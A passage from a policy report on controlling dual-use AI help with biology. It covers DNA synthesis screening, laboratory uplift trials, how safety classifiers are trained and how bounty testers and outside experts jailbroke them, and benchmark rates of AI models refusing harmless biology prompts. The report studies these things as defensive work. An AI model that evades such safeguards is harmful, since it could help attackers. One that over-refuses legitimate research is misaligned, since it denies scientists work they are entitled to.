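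The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which runs the system, says adoption was voluntary. But its *Frequently Asked Questions* also says some countries are considering legislation, import restrictions and preferences in government purchasing. The possibility of such rules may have encouraged companies to cooperate. They also had little reason to refuse, since hardly any customer would choose a different copier to copy money.

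The software that blocks copying of banknote images seems to have imposed only a tiny burden. In 2003, the Federal Reserve set aside $2.9 million for research on deterring counterfeiting. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) says that customers will notice no difference in performance and that the software does not track them. Some artists complained that it would interfere with lawful pictures of money, but central banks in countries that use the system provide images for lawful uses.

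It is less clear how much counterfeiting the system prevents. The CBCDG says that levels of counterfeiting are low, but banknotes have many other security features. Reid writes in Currency News that amateurs, one of four kinds of counterfeiter, photocopy or scan notes and produce fakes that are easy to detect. The block is aimed at amateurs. A professional with a printing press can work without a copier, and anyone can look for software that lacks the detector. Central banks can tolerate this because one forged note does little damage. They evidently still find the system useful, since they have renewed the agreement for the watermark technology until the end of 2029, and the CBCDG now has 36 members.

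Central banks design both the banknote and the detector, so they can put a mark on exactly what they want to block. False positives are rare because almost nothing else contains the mark. AI developers can't mark dangerous biology questions in this way, so a safety classifier has to recognize them however the user words them.

### Synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA online from suppliers that make it from chemicals. This has sped up vaccine development and basic research. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus this way, which meant that a person no longer needed a sample of a virus to make it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says this showed that the technology was dual-use. Private organizations developed screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s, and in 2009 some suppliers formed a consortium to develop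 voluntary safeguards.

DNA suppliers that screen their orders check both the sequence and the buyer. Software compares the ordered sequence with known "sequences of concern," stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier makes sure that the customer has a legitimate use, such as developing a vaccine. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, also recommends keeping records of who receives such sequences. To avoid hindering ordinary research, US rules issued in 2024 let suppliers exempt matching sequences that pose no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

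A DNA supplier has more information for detecting misuse than an AI developer does, because the supplier knows exactly what it is making and where it will send it.

Tests suggest that screening software can work well but that DNA suppliers do not always use it well. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a test of four screening programs on harmful sequences that AI had redesigned to look different. Two of the programs detected the sequences reliably even in short pieces, and upgrades improved the other two. But *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a plan from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes how a short fragment of the Ebola genome was ordered and delivered to a shared office without anyone asking a question. The fragment was not a whole virus, and one purchase cannot show how common such lapses are.

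Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes these as conditions for victory, which implies that suppliers have not met them yet. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers are lax, because even a 90% pass rate would offer little protection against someone who knew which suppliers had failed.

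American policy has moved gradually from advice to requirements. The health department issued guidance in 2010, and the 2024 rules told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. On November 5, 2026 the White House replaced those rules with a stricter policy, which will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes:

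- Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers. Until now suppliers have mostly vouched for themselves.
- Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
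- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Other experts pointed out that the policy does not apply abroad or to machines that laboratories already own, and that NIST may not get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a great deal of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers.

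The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded buyers. A supplier that sells only to them can skip screening and undercut competitors that pay for it. This gives suppliers that screen a reason to want a common rule, and NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also describes industry support as a source of political momentum, but warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules.

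Bills to cover everyone have support from both parties but have not passed. The House version was introduced on August 31, 2026, and sent to a committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI now hopes for a law early in the next Congress. Until a law passes, a future president could weaken the policy without a vote in Congress.

The United Kingdom and the European Union have their own initiatives, according to Hopkins. In August 2026 Britain was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026). If the US Congress required screening of all DNA sold in the United States, foreign suppliers would also have to screen to keep their American customers. Hopkins thinks this could spread screening without a treaty, much as trade restrictions encouraged countries to join the Chemical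 Weapons Convention.

### How DNA screening can support restrictions on AI

An AI model can help someone design a virus but cannot make one by itself. Christine Wormuth, a former US Army secretary who leads NTI, argues that the purchase of synthetic DNA is a good point to detect and prevent harm because it is where "digital ideas become physical reality."

A check at this point works the same way whether the buyer's design came from a chatbot with safeguards, an open-weight model without them or a textbook. That is useful because only 3% of biological design tools had any safeguards in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. The article also reports that an investigation by two research organizations rated 13 such tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source.

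Two imperfect barriers can also be much better than one. Suppose AI safeguards and DNA screening would each stop 80% of would-be attackers on their own. If the two barriers were independent, together they would stop 96%. The real figure would probably be lower, because someone skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the other.

Screening can also make repeated attempts risky for the attacker. Someone can often reword a question that a chatbot refuses and try again, but under the new US policy, screening services must report suspicious orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. If each supplier independently caught 90% of dangerous orders, someone who placed three such orders would have a one in a thousand chance of escaping notice. Investigators can also use records to trace an order that looked harmless at the time.

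In June 2026 the heads of the major AI companies joined scientists and former officials in asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. Their letter, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), calls screening one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures available. Screening costs AI companies almost nothing and might let them answer more biology questions safely, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept costly restrictions on themselves.

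Monrad and colleagues warn that many current screening methods may be inadequate against AI agents unless suppliers update them. New laboratory techniques have also made it insufficient to screen only gene-length sequences, so the group is working on ways to screen shorter pieces. They are optimistic about these improvements but say they would shift their efforts elsewhere if screening stopped working. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

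### Why some of the controls lasted

Encryption controls lasted for decades while most buyers were governments and few companies made the equipment. Governments relaxed them after ordinary customers began to want strong encryption and anyone could copy the software. Neither problem affects the watermark detector, because almost nobody wants to copy banknotes and a limited number of companies make the most popular copiers and image programs. Drug ingredients fall in between, because they are hard to make but easy to smuggle or to extract from a legal product.

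By this standard, AI safeguards against biological weapons have better prospects than similar safeguards in computer security, because few customers ask about dangerous viruses while many want help finding and testing flaws in software. A company that blocks such help may lose business to competitors, as American encryption companies did. In either field, a developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer control how they are used, just as officials could not stop the spread of PGP.

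How long a control lasts can be a misleading measure of success. The pharmacy rules are still in force, although the best study found no effect on how many people used methamphetamine. The effect of the 1995 operation wore off within 18 months, but at first it cut hospital admissions in half. Temporary protection is worth more if people use the time to prepare. The IFP plan defends DNA screening partly because it would give people time to build other defenses.

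Controls also have to keep up with the people evading them. Lawmakers took three to five years to close each gap in the rules on drug ingredients, while the price of methamphetamine returned to its earlier level within four months of the 1995 operation. The new US policy on DNA calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI wants Congress to require one every two. AI changes faster than either schedule. A law that requires effective screening but lets a technical agency update the tests would adapt faster than one that specifies the screening method, provided the agency has enough money.

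## Controlled tests: how much models help, and what blocking that help costs

Researchers can roughly measure how much a model would help an attacker and how many harmless requests its safeguards block. AI models from mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer but made little measurable difference in a laboratory. Anthropic believes its newer models could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Safety classifiers now cost little to run, but the strictest still block many harmless questions about subjects close to dangerous ones.

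### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people, most of them undergraduates, tried to learn the skills for building a virus. Almost none had experience with this kind of work. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in versions without safety classifiers.

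The three core tasks required participants to grow human cells, join pieces of DNA, and get cells to produce an AAV, the kind of virus that carries genes in gene therapy. Nobody taught them how to do this or told them which materials to choose. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 47 experts in biosecurity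 or virology to predict the outcome. Their forecasts, 27% with AI and 12% without it, were also too high.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the group with AI, 69% of people managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have been slightly harmful or quite useful. They also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend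 that was not statistically significant.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon. Participants started with a laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take years.

### Novices at a computer

A second study found much more uplift, but on problems that people could solve at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult questions from eight sets of biology tests. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required programming and took up to 13 hours. Novices without AI got about 5% right, and those with AI got more than 17%.

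Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure compares odds, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of 17% to 5%, but the effect is large by either measure. Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four test sets the experts had attempted. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

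The study was small. Only ten people, none with a science background, worked on the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some participants in the other group secretly used AI, though most of those answering written questions had little reason to cheat.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Both groups had received the paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that some uplift comes from finding the right source quickly.

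Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards of the time hardly limited dangerous use. That may be too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, and a model might respond differently to an open request for help with a weapon. Still, the questions covered knowledge that an attacker could use.

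### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

Many skeptics have long thought that the need for laboratory skill protects the public more than a lack of information does. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, an essay from early 2024, argued that making a new biological weapon takes expertise, special equipment and many experiments, and that anyone who had all of these probably wouldn't need AI. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, similarly emphasizes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. She calls the move from digital plans to physical work "a significant pinch point," but says automation and better training tools might weaken this barrier.

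The laboratory trial partly supports this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. Participants who had AI also became less convinced over time that it was helping them.

Two of the trial's results fit the skeptics' view less well. Growing cells takes a lot of hands-on skill, yet more than half of the people with only the internet learned to do it. And on the DNA task, the AI models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, a failure of knowledge that a better model could correct. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had found improvements that made one DNA-cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. This suggests that models were getting better at the kind of work where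 they had given participants bad advice in the trial, though it doesn't show that a novice could carry out the improved procedure.

The need for laboratory skill also does little to stop an attacker who already has it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." The company treats the model as capable of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model falls short of the threshold for helping with new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether someone with an undergraduate's technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make a weapon. When Anthropic later revised the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of the same model, it said the model could give a malicious actor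 capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

Anthropic has mixed incentives in judging its own product. A reputation for powerful models may attract customers, but declaring a model dangerous obliges the company to block some sales. Hong and colleagues' trial can't show whether Anthropic is right, because it tested older models on people with almost no training.

Legitimate experts also benefit from the models, so blocking advanced biology questions would deprive them of useful help. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

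Better evidence will probably keep arriving after models are released. One of the trial's researchers, in reflections published by the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), pointed out that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. The trial's laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A developer therefore has to choose its safeguards before anyone has measured how much the model would help an attacker, which is much easier when the safeguards have few drawbacks.

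### How a safety classifier learns from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers mostly on examples that other AI models write. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a "constitution," which lists what the classifier should allow and what it should block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.
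2. A language model that has not learned to refuse requests writes many questions and answers for each item on the list.
3. Other software translates and rewords these examples and adds simulated jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize a subject in many forms.
4. The developer adds a large set of harmless requests, which teaches the classifier what not to block.
5. The developer trains two classifiers on all this material. One checks the user's request. The other checks the main model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through.
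6. The developer sets a threshold for how confident a classifier must be before it blocks anything. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also causes more false positives.

If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the constitution and train the classifiers again, without retraining the main model. The list of permitted subjects matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because without it a classifier might learn to block every question that mentions a toxin.

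### What the classifiers cost

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and people sometimes cite the best results of each as if they came from a single version. To test the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on most dangerous questions, and offered up to $15,000 for success. About 183 took an active part and spent, by the researchers' estimate, more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions, though the most successful person got fully detailed answers to six. But this version also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical as a commercial product.

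The second version was far more practical. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computation needed to produce the model's answers by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, this version covered only chemical weapons, and the attempts came from an automated test rather than from people who could adapt to the safeguard.

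Even a classifier that often fails could offer a lot of protection if an attacker needs many correct answers. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that their classifiers could greatly reduce how much a model helps an attacker, though they call it illustrative. A real attacker might already know some of the steps, or keep trying until an answer gets through.

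A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper and stronger system from Anthropic. Its classifiers assess each answer together with the request that prompted it, whereas the older ones assessed the two separately. A very cheap check first monitors the main model's internal activity as it writes the answer. This check passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a more capable classifier, and the two results together determine whether the answer is blocked.

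In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. That is about a third less than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design on real traffic, which is a fairer comparison than the earlier figure of 0.38%. The extra computing fell much further, to 3.5% of what the older system added. If the older system added roughly 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as in the 2025 tests, the new one adds less than 1%.

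The new system also held up better against attack. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. However, a closely related system had also withstood the bounty program, and expert testers outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A developer therefore can't count on a classifier like this to stop everyone, though it can apparently stop most people.

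A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over everyone who uses the product, so the rate in one field can be much higher. If 1% of requests concern biology and all of the refusals fall on those, the classifier blocks 5% of biology requests. At that rate, the classifier in the earlier example, which used invented numbers, stopped about 526 harmless requests for every dangerous one. The true share of biology requests blocked is unknown, but Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary conversations.

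The disruption to users also depends on how much the rules cover. At launch, the classifiers on Fable 5 covered computer security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, according to The Decoder. They were triggered in up to 5% of sessions, far more often than the narrower system. A developer that is unsure where the danger lies may prefer broad rules, even though they interrupt its customers more often.

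### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Capability removal aims to keep a model from learning dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by training several models from scratch on filtered text.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a simple search for terms that often appear in papers on dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stay in the training data. A small AI classifier then checks the flagged documents and removes those it classifies as dangerous. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The researchers also trained a model with a cruder filter, which removed every flagged document.

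The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and in one format they scored no better than random guessing. They still did poorly on those questions after the researchers retrained them on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. Other safeguards usually fail after much less retraining. Such resistance to retraining is especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them.

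Filtering may work less well on the most capable models, which are far larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter models tested. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts, as the AAV test with Anthropic's models suggests. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in a request, so someone who already had the right papers could still get help understanding them.

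O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not harm other abilities, but they left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap heavily with the material they had removed. This was a sensible way to check whether the filter damaged everything else. However, it did not measure the loss to virologists, who would probably bear most of the harm from filtering.

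Developers may be able to reduce that loss. Since a filtered model can use information supplied in a request, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect it to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. A vetted virologist would regain much of the missing knowledge, while the public version would still lack it. This works only if the developer controls access to the database, and nobody has shown that a large model would be as useful to a virologist this way as one trained on the material.

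### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Developers choose which test results to publish about their own safeguards, so independent measurements are valuable. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test created at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization. The test checks whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and whether it answers safe ones. A model could get a perfect score on the first part by refusing everything, or on the second by answering everything.

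Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the test's 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

- 249 prompts concern the most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse these for almost everyone.
- 149 prompts concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse these for the public but answer them for verified researchers.
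- 144 prompts concern harmless biology. Many of these are deliberately close to the boundary, such as basic questions about bioweapons or biosafety, and models should answer all of them.

The researchers gave each prompt to each model ten times, and three other AI models judged whether the response contained what the user had asked for. They tested 52 models from ten developers in the spring and summer of 2026. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from that autumn. The table groups the first two tiers as hazardous prompts.

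| Model and developer | When tested in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Spring or summer | 5.6% | Nearly all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | May | 45.5% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | July | 73.5% | Within about 2 points of May |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Spring or summer | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
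| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Early November | About 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 29 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | November 5 | About 99% | 56.7% |

None of the 52 models in the original test refused at least 95% of the hazardous prompts while also answering at least 95% of the harmless ones. The models that refused more than 90% of the hazardous prompts all came from Anthropic, and each also refused at least 10% of the harmless ones. The safeguards that developers had chosen to use therefore did not perfectly separate dangerous biology questions from useful ones.

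But developers can reduce this tradeoff. In one week, Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of the harmless prompts to 56.7%, or about 28 more of the 144, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. SecureBio traces the change to the safeguards around the model, and Anthropic had said that it was reducing its classifiers' false positives. About 31% of the model's refusals of harmless prompts in late October were apparently unnecessary, since Anthropic eliminated that share within a week while barely lowering the model's score on hazardous prompts. Google got Gemini 3.1 Pro to refuse many more hazardous prompts without refusing many more harmless ones.

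Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio can help compare the two autumn models, if every prompt within a group counts equally. In November, Opus 5.5 blocked about 99% of the hazardous prompts and 43% of the harmless ones, for a ratio of about 2.3. Grok 4.7 blocked about 80% of the hazardous prompts and 1–3% of the harmless ones, for a ratio of at least 27. By this measure, Grok's safeguards were much better targeted.

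Grok also answered about 80 of the 398 hazardous prompts, compared with about 4 for Opus 5.5. If Grok were as strict as Opus 5.5, it would block another 19% of the hazardous prompts, but also about another 41% of the harmless ones. The extra strictness is worthwhile only if answering all the hazardous prompts would do at least a little more than twice as much harm as answering all the harmless ones would do good. That could easily be true of a model that could contribute to a pandemic. If the model adds little to what an attacker can find elsewhere, Grok's approach is probably better.

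These percentages don't describe everyday use, because many of the harmless prompts are on subjects close to the boundary. The Claude models with the most false positives in the original test mostly refused prompts of that kind. A student asking about photosynthesis would rarely be refused. A high refusal score also includes refusals of second-tier prompts, which should be answered for a verified virologist. Unless a developer offers trusted access, some of the refusals that BioTIER counts as good safety would hinder research.

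A test at launch can also become outdated quickly. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later, again because of changes to the safeguards around it. Changing safeguards lets developers correct false positives in days, but it can weaken protection just as quickly. A customer or regulator who relied on the October score would not know that the refusal rate had fallen.

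Attackers could also use more permissive models, though their answers may have been less useful. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model that did best among the open-weight models in the original test, refused only 47.1% of them.

BioTIER records whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone. It tests single requests, without follow-up questions or jailbreaks. A 99% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean a 99% reduction in risk. The reduction could be smaller if attackers learn to get around the safeguards, or if the few requests the model still answers are the ones that matter most to them.

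A more direct test would repeat the laboratory trial with three groups: one using only the internet, one using a model with its safeguards, and one using the same model without them. This would be expensive, because by a standard calculation it would need about 250 people in each group, or 750 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. The trial also could not show how many people would try to make a weapon or how hard they would work at it, because the participants would be volunteers making a virus for gene therapy.

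## What happened when developers restricted their own models

In June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, and sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker one. The company later let Fable answer most everyday health questions, but only customers it has vetted can use the model for professional biology. Anthropic has probably lost some sales as a result, although blocking biology also let it start selling the model to everyone else sooner. The restriction has been in place for about six months, while some rivals have restricted their models much less.

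### From a narrow block to a broad one

Anthropic used to block as little biology as it could. In 2025 it tried not to hinder legitimate customers, because doing so would have made Claude less helpful than rival models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it was concentrating on the worst biological weapons, such as those that could cause a pandemic, rather than trying to block every one that might kill people.

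By the time Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it was no longer certain that a narrow block was enough. It now worried about well-resourced groups as well as amateurs, and its models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore set Fable's classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry and many about computer security. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead, and the user saw a notice each time.

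Anthropic chose a broad block because a precise one is hard to build. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Answering every question about growing viruses or isolating toxins could help a weapons program, but a classifier that blocked them all would also stop this kind of work. The company said that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months.

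The block cost Anthropic revenue compared with releasing Fable under its old, narrow block, but less than waiting for a precise classifier would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn $100 million a week, including $5 million from biology. Blocking biology for eight weeks would cost $40 million, while holding back the whole model for that long would cost $800 million. Both losses would be smaller in practice, because customers could buy an older model in the meantime.

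The case is good evidence that a company will give up a small part of its sales to sell the rest. There is also some evidence that Anthropic will hold back an entire model for a while. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to a limited group of organizations that defend important software. The public got access to a model that powerful about two months later.

### Which biology Fable answers now

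On August 7 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules used to train its biology classifier, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and had retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced the number of biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, by about 85%. Fable could now explain a patient's lab results or help a student with biology homework. Requests on professional subjects such as virology still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

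A month later, when it released version 5.1, Anthropic described the 85% reduction more narrowly, as a drop in how often the classifier fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This description leaves out professional research. No one outside Anthropic has published a check of either claim.

Even if total fallbacks fell by 85%, the value of the blocked work probably fell by much less. Suppose the classifier used to block 100 sessions, of which 85 were everyday questions worth $1 each and 15 were professional ones worth $50 each. Unblocking the everyday questions would restore $85 of the $835 in lost value, or about 10%.

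The professional work appears to be valuable. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organizations tested the designs and found that nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. The comparison is Anthropic's own, but if it is roughly right, a drug company without access lacks a large advantage.

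On August 27, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers around the world, but biologists and chemists could use them only with the weaker Opus models.

Version 5.1 kept the restrictions on professional biology. By the time version 5.2 came out in November, life scientists could apply for access to its less restricted form, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Public users who don't work in biology seem to lose very little. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the less restricted one 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

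### How trusted access works

A customer who wants fewer safeguards applies to the developer, which checks who the customer is and what the work involves. If the developer approves, it relaxes the classifiers for that field and leaves the others on. A virologist can then ask detailed questions about viruses but still can't get help breaking into a computer network. The developer usually also keeps records to look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

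Anthropic runs one such program for life scientists and another for computer security, which it describes in its guidance for customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the company's similar arrangement.

| Program | Who can join | What they gain | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists, at first only from US organizations | Help with professional research and development | 30 days of records by default for Mythos models |
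| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security professionals | Fewer interruptions to work such as analyzing malware | The same, but some customers may opt out for now |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI | More detailed answers on dual-use biology, but no help with weapons | OpenAI watches for abuse |

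OpenAI says it considers an applying institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. It also admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work. Applicants must apply through their account representative, so an independent scientist or a small laboratory without a contract has no obvious way to apply.

Vetting also takes time. In June Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join in the coming weeks. It had enrolled its first participants by late August, in partnership with the US government, and in September it was still preparing to admit the wider profession. Most professional biologists therefore had no way around the broad block at least through the summer.

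The BioTIER tests showed that Google tightened the biology safeguards on its public models during 2026, while xAI loosened its own. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models for years, so it could not reserve any part of those models for vetted users.

Trusted access gives a developer power over its customers, and Anthropic may become a competitor to some of them. It has set up a laboratory for physical biology work as it expands into drug research, according to Geo News' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026). Anthropic's protein designers were using Mythos 5 when other companies' scientists could not. There is no evidence that Anthropic restricted access for biology to gain this advantage, and it also wants drug companies as customers. But a drug company that it turned away could reasonably wonder whether competition was the motive, which is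 an argument for letting someone else decide who qualifies.

### A proposal to check users instead of guessing

A classifier has to judge a request mostly by its words, which an attacker can choose. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. A chatbot would refuse to explain how, but it might answer a series of ordinary questions whose answers together provide the same information. One such question, which a vaccine researcher would also ask, is which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognize.

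Wybitul proposes deciding such cases by who is asking:

1. Experts divide a field into categories of knowledge and rate how dangerous each one is.
2. The developer decides what proof of identity or training each category requires. Basic biology needs none. Gene-editing protocols might need an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, and details of viral surface proteins might need a biosafety certificate.
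3. As the model writes an answer, another system works out which category it belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the right proof, the system refuses and explains how to get verified. In borderline cases it could answer but keep a more detailed record.

Wybitul argues that verification cannot leave users worse off if the developer applies it only to requests it would otherwise refuse, because users can either get verified or accept the refusal, as they do now. Requiring verification for questions that models currently answer is harder to justify, because it burdens people who had no trouble before. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, though it would affect virologists far more than most people.

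Nobody has shown that the whole system works. It would still need a classifier to sort the answers, and the classifier would make the usual errors. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of facts that harmless work also needs. The developer would know who asked each question, and a leak could expose a company's research plans. Scientists in countries without the right certificates could be shut out, so Wybitul suggests reviewing their applications by hand.

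A training certificate doesn't show that the holder's project is peaceful, and a government weapons program could employ qualified virologists. Identity checks should therefore work better against amateurs and lone attackers than against states, unless the developer also vets the institution and its government.

### Complaints and concessions

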